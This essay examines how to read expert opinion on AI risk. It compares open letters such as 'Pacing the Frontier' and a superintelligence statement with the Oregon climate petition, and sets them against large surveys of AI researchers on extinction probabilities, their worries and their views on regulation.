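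Only employees of leading AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026. Its signatories warn that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such development. By September, 1,386 people had signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

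Unusually, an outsider can estimate a denominator for this letter from staff counts at two of the labs. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on the day of publication, shows 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees that month, according to Palazzolo's staff chart, *OpenAI*. For Anthropic there is only a rough figure of 5,000, from Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026).

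| Company | Signatories, 28 July 2026 | Approximate staff | Share who had signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,000 | 11% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 4,500 | 7% |

Another 252 people had signed by September. Even if they all worked at one company, the share of staff who signed would reach only about 16% at Anthropic or 13% at OpenAI. The share who signed is a minimum level of support among all staff. The list includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, so the share of researchers who signed could be higher or lower. Google and Meta employ so many people outside AI that the share of their total staff who signed would not be very informative.

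Support at this level is still striking from people whose employers profit from fast progress. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, made a similar point about the companies' bitter rivalries in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). But Amodei and several co-founders signed at Anthropic, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026), so the signatories weren't defying their employers. A company that fears losing ground by slowing down alone also has a commercial reason to want rules that slow its rivals.

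The signatories seem to have wanted different things, as the Pause letter's signatories did. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help create common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, so outsiders can't ask them what they meant.

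Politicians are less concerned with such distinctions. A week after the letter's publication, US Congressman Josh Gottheimer supported it in a press release from his office, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), which cited the "more than 1,300 employees at frontier AI labs" who had signed it.

### The case for an open form

FLI returned to open signup in 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a ban on AI far more capable than people until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It had 134,015 signatures by mid-2026.

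The Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered the statement when it had about 50,000 signatures and highlighted five Nobel laureates, the two most-cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and political figures from left and right. Those are the names to examine for expertise, though the Nobel laureates are not necessarily all experts on AI. Bengio and Hinton signed, and both had previously signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and co-written the *Science* paper. The signature total doesn't separate AI researchers from everyone else. Even if 5,000 AI researchers had signed, they would make up less than 4% of the roughly 134,000 signatories. The 84,000 signatures added after the newsletter probably reflect FLI's publicity more than expert opinion.

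But an open-signup letter has several advantages over a curated statement. Readers don't have to trust the organisers' choice of signatories, because a researcher in Santiago or Johannesburg can sign without knowing anyone at Ditchley Park, and organisers can't leave out awkward supporters to keep the list respectable. When a bishop, a socialist and a conservative broadcaster agree on something, shared training or funding doesn't explain it well.

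Public names also let people check signatures and contact signatories, which anonymous survey answers do not. LeCun could disown his false signature because it was public, and Struckman and Kupiec could write to signatories because their names were listed. A public list can also embolden people who thought they were alone in worrying, which the Center for AI Safety gave as a purpose of its 2023 statement.

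Non-experts' signatures add almost nothing to the evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous. They matter most for judging public support, which is one of the statement's two conditions for lifting the ban, but a poll measures that better. One released with the statement found that about two in three US adults thought nobody should create superintelligence at least until it is proven safe and controllable. That would be more than 170 million people, over a thousand times as many as signed. The signatures add some evidence of how strongly people feel, since signers acted without a pollster asking them.

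Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, criticised the statement for not explaining how a ban would work. The writer Scott Alexander and others replied that agreement on a goal can motivate people to work out the details. Ball later joined OpenAI and signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks for help with some of those details.

### The Oregon Petition

Climate science has a much older example of a long list that misled people about expert opinion. In 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organisation, began collecting signatures from Americans with science degrees. The signers declared that there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that greenhouse gases were causing, or would cause, catastrophic heating of the atmosphere. The petition eventually had 31,487 names, almost exactly as many as the Pause letter. Of the signers, 9,029 reported having a PhD, and the organisers'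 own breakdown listed 39 climatologists.

Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman took the other approach in *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009). They invited 10,257 Earth scientists to answer a short survey, and 3,146 did. Of those respondents, 82% said human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures, as did 75 of the 77 climate specialists who were actively publishing on the subject.

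The petition and the survey covered different questions, since someone can believe that people are warming the planet and doubt that the result will be catastrophic. The survey also had a response rate of only 31%. But politicians used the petition to argue that scientists were deeply divided over whether humans cause warming at all, and on that question 77 answers from relevant experts were far more informative than 31,487 signatures.

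In 2001 *Scientific American* followed up with signers of the petition, roughly as Struckman and Kupiec did with signers of the Pause letter. It took a random sample of 30 signers who claimed a PhD in a climate-related field and identified 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, six said they would not sign it again, three could not remember it, five never replied, and one had died.

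## What surveys of AI researchers find

Doran and Zimmerman could say what share of Earth scientists held a view because they knew whom they had invited. Surveys of AI researchers can work the same way. The organisers choose a group without regard to its opinions, ask everyone the same question and count the answers on both sides. A researcher who thinks talk of extinction is absurd is missing from a warning letter but counts in a survey as a 0%. Respondents can also give the probability they assign to a catastrophe, which the Dialogue statements omit.

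Since 2023, two research teams have each collected answers from thousands of AI researchers, and their best-known results seem to conflict. In one survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. In the other, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI.

### A median of 5%

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, tried to reach everyone who published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals. Katja Grace leads the surveys at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about catastrophe would have no special reason to accept, and it offered $50. By late October 2023, 15% of those with working email addresses had responded, a total of 2,778 people.

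Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

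The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

The answers to the second question are too high to be consistent with the answers to the first. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet people who saw the narrower question gave higher numbers, and chance alone would produce so large a gap between the means in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The 5% is therefore a rough sign of how seriously these researchers take the risk, and Grace and colleagues warn against treating the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

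To check for participation bias, the team looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Neither gap seems to have changed the results much. Academics and industry researchers had the same median answer on extinction, 5%, and highly cited researchers were about as likely as everyone else to give at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome.

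### What researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) drew on a wider population. The team, at University College London (UCL), listed researchers whose AI papers were posted to a large online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. In June and July 2024, they invited a random sample of 99,516 to take the survey without payment, and they analysed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The analysed responses amount to 4.3% of the invitations.

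Of these researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will share human values and stay under human control.

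These results are compatible with a median of 5%. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction can still worry more about false information if they think AI is almost certain to spread it. Grace's respondents seem to have reasoned this way. When asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% said that false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, more than for any other scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh by extreme concern.

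Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to say how good or bad the long-run result would be. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam's popular account of the UCL results, answers "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because the 3% in the survey includes only researchers who worry about existential risk more than anything else. The others may worry about it a great deal or not at all.

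That share also depends on how the team defined its categories. They counted "disempowerment" (1.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) separately from existential risk, though Grace's question covered disempowerment as well as extinction. Adding these three categories to existential risk and to alignment and control gives a total of at most 12%. But grouping as broadly elsewhere would combine misuse with malicious use, for up to about 20%, so everyday harms would still rank first.

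### The dispute over method

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined Grace's invitation after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that many of the questions took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required people to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the email and suspects that other busy, senior people did the same. Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received money from funders who have supported campaigns about existential risk.

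O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that Grace's team treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that this hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. The format also keeps respondents from describing the risks in other terms.

Grace replied to the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. To test whether people with a long-standing fear of AI had pushed up the result, Grace looked only at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. Few people left at the questions about extinction, since 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Grace also considers the UCL survey weaker, because its response rate was about 4% and its organisers reported no effort to measure how non-respondents differed. The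 UCL team do acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

Dietterich's complaint about assumptions is fair for the question on long-run outcomes, but the three extinction questions contain no such assumption and produced similar answers. Grace's reply is convincing about enthusiasts but less so about sceptics who, like Dietterich, did not take part, because nobody knows what they would have answered.

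A modest difference between respondents and non-respondents could change the headline median. On the question about long-run outcomes, which everyone saw, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad result. If 48% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for the whole group would be below 5%. Even then, nearly half of all the researchers invited would put the chance at 5% or higher. The finding that a large share of the field sees a real risk is therefore much less fragile than the exact median.

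Grace concedes that the answers vary with the wording and that it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to extinction rather than lesser catastrophes. In a separate study, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that this explains the 5%, because people who meant a tiny number would more naturally have typed 0 or 1.

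### How the choice of people changes the answer

Anyone who chooses which experts to quote can support almost any estimate of AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. A group's median estimate can also vary widely depending on how the group was formed.

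| Group | Date | Answers | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six leading AI venues | October 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, with no time limit | 5% |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard book event | March 2026 | 89 | The same as for the authors, assuming that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" | 40–60% |

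The 59 leaders were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for prominent people in that field. Most people who work full-time on preventing a catastrophe presumably took the job because they thought the catastrophe was fairly likely.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports risk estimates from a Harvard audience that had come to hear Nate Soares discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The median estimate was in the 40–60% range before the talk and the 60–80% range afterwards. People new to the arguments began with estimates similar to those of people who knew them well, so greater familiarity doesn't explain the high starting point.

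Besides how they were selected, the three groups differed in what they were asked and when. The leaders could include nuclear war or a pandemic in their estimates, but only through 2100. The Harvard question ruled out outside intervention, which probably raised the answers, and respondents chose from ranges instead of writing in a number. Both groups answered more than two years after the conference authors, and AI had improved a great deal in that time.

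The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement allows a cleaner comparison, because pollsters have asked several groups about the same wording. Kestin and Soares found that 93% of their audience agreed with it before the talk, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates and 70% in a 2023 poll of American voters. The dates still differ, but the wording cannot account for any of the gaps between groups.

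### Evidence since 2024

Both large surveys are now old. When the first UCL results appeared, Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) noted that the team had collected its answers before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem step by step before responding. Grace ran another survey in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but they still seem to be unpublished. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a November paper that compares the answers of 241 AI models with those of human researchers, still uses the 1,321 answers from 2023.

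Researchers may have become more worried since then, but the earlier surveys are a reason not to assume so. Between Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT launched, and respondents' forecast for when machines could do every task better than people moved thirteen years earlier. But their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

The most substantial newer evidence is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The panel gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations took no additional steps to reduce the risks. The figure for AI systems with dangerous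 capabilities was 21.5%.

Those numbers are not comparable with Grace's 5%. Saeri and colleagues counted either more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single very destructive hurricane can cause losses that large. A Delphi panel also isn't designed to estimate what share of a profession holds a view.

The panel's priorities resembled those of the researchers in the UCL survey. Each expert chose three top concerns from the full list, and no more than 27% of them chose any single risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by the concentration of power.

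### The warnings' claims and the survey answers

The claim that extreme risk is possible has broad support. At least 64% of Grace's respondents gave some chance to an extremely bad outcome, and the 58% who put that chance at 5% or higher could consistently sign a statement that AI "could" cause one. Support falls when the wording is stronger. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 327 language-technology researchers, in which only 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

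Grace's survey also bears on the Venice signatories' claim that "experts agree" AI will probably surpass human intelligence within decades. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. But when the team asked about occupations instead of tasks, the 50% date moved to 2116. Many researchers evidently expect such machines within decades, but it is too strong to say that experts agree.

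Support for more work on safety is clearer. Of 1,329 respondents, 70% said society should give AI safety research more priority than it had in 2023, up from 49% in 2016. The question defined safety research broadly enough to include work on making AI systems easier to understand. Neither team reports asking about the demand that one-third of spending go to safety, and the 70% would include someone who wanted safety's share to rise from 2% to 4%.

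Surveys provide the least evidence on whether researchers support strict regulation, mainly because the two teams report no question about whether governments should register powerful models, demand safety cases or be ready to halt development. The nearest question in Grace's survey was about which pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one, so a call to slow down would divide the field.

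In the UCL survey, two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects, and almost everyone wanted regulators to consider how AI affects different groups. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts who, like the public, wanted more regulation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers whether governments should pass regulation now, but only for AI systems that might have experiences of their own. The average answer was almost exactly neutral. A researcher could want developers held responsible and favour more regulation in general, but oppose a law that lets a government halt the training of a new model.
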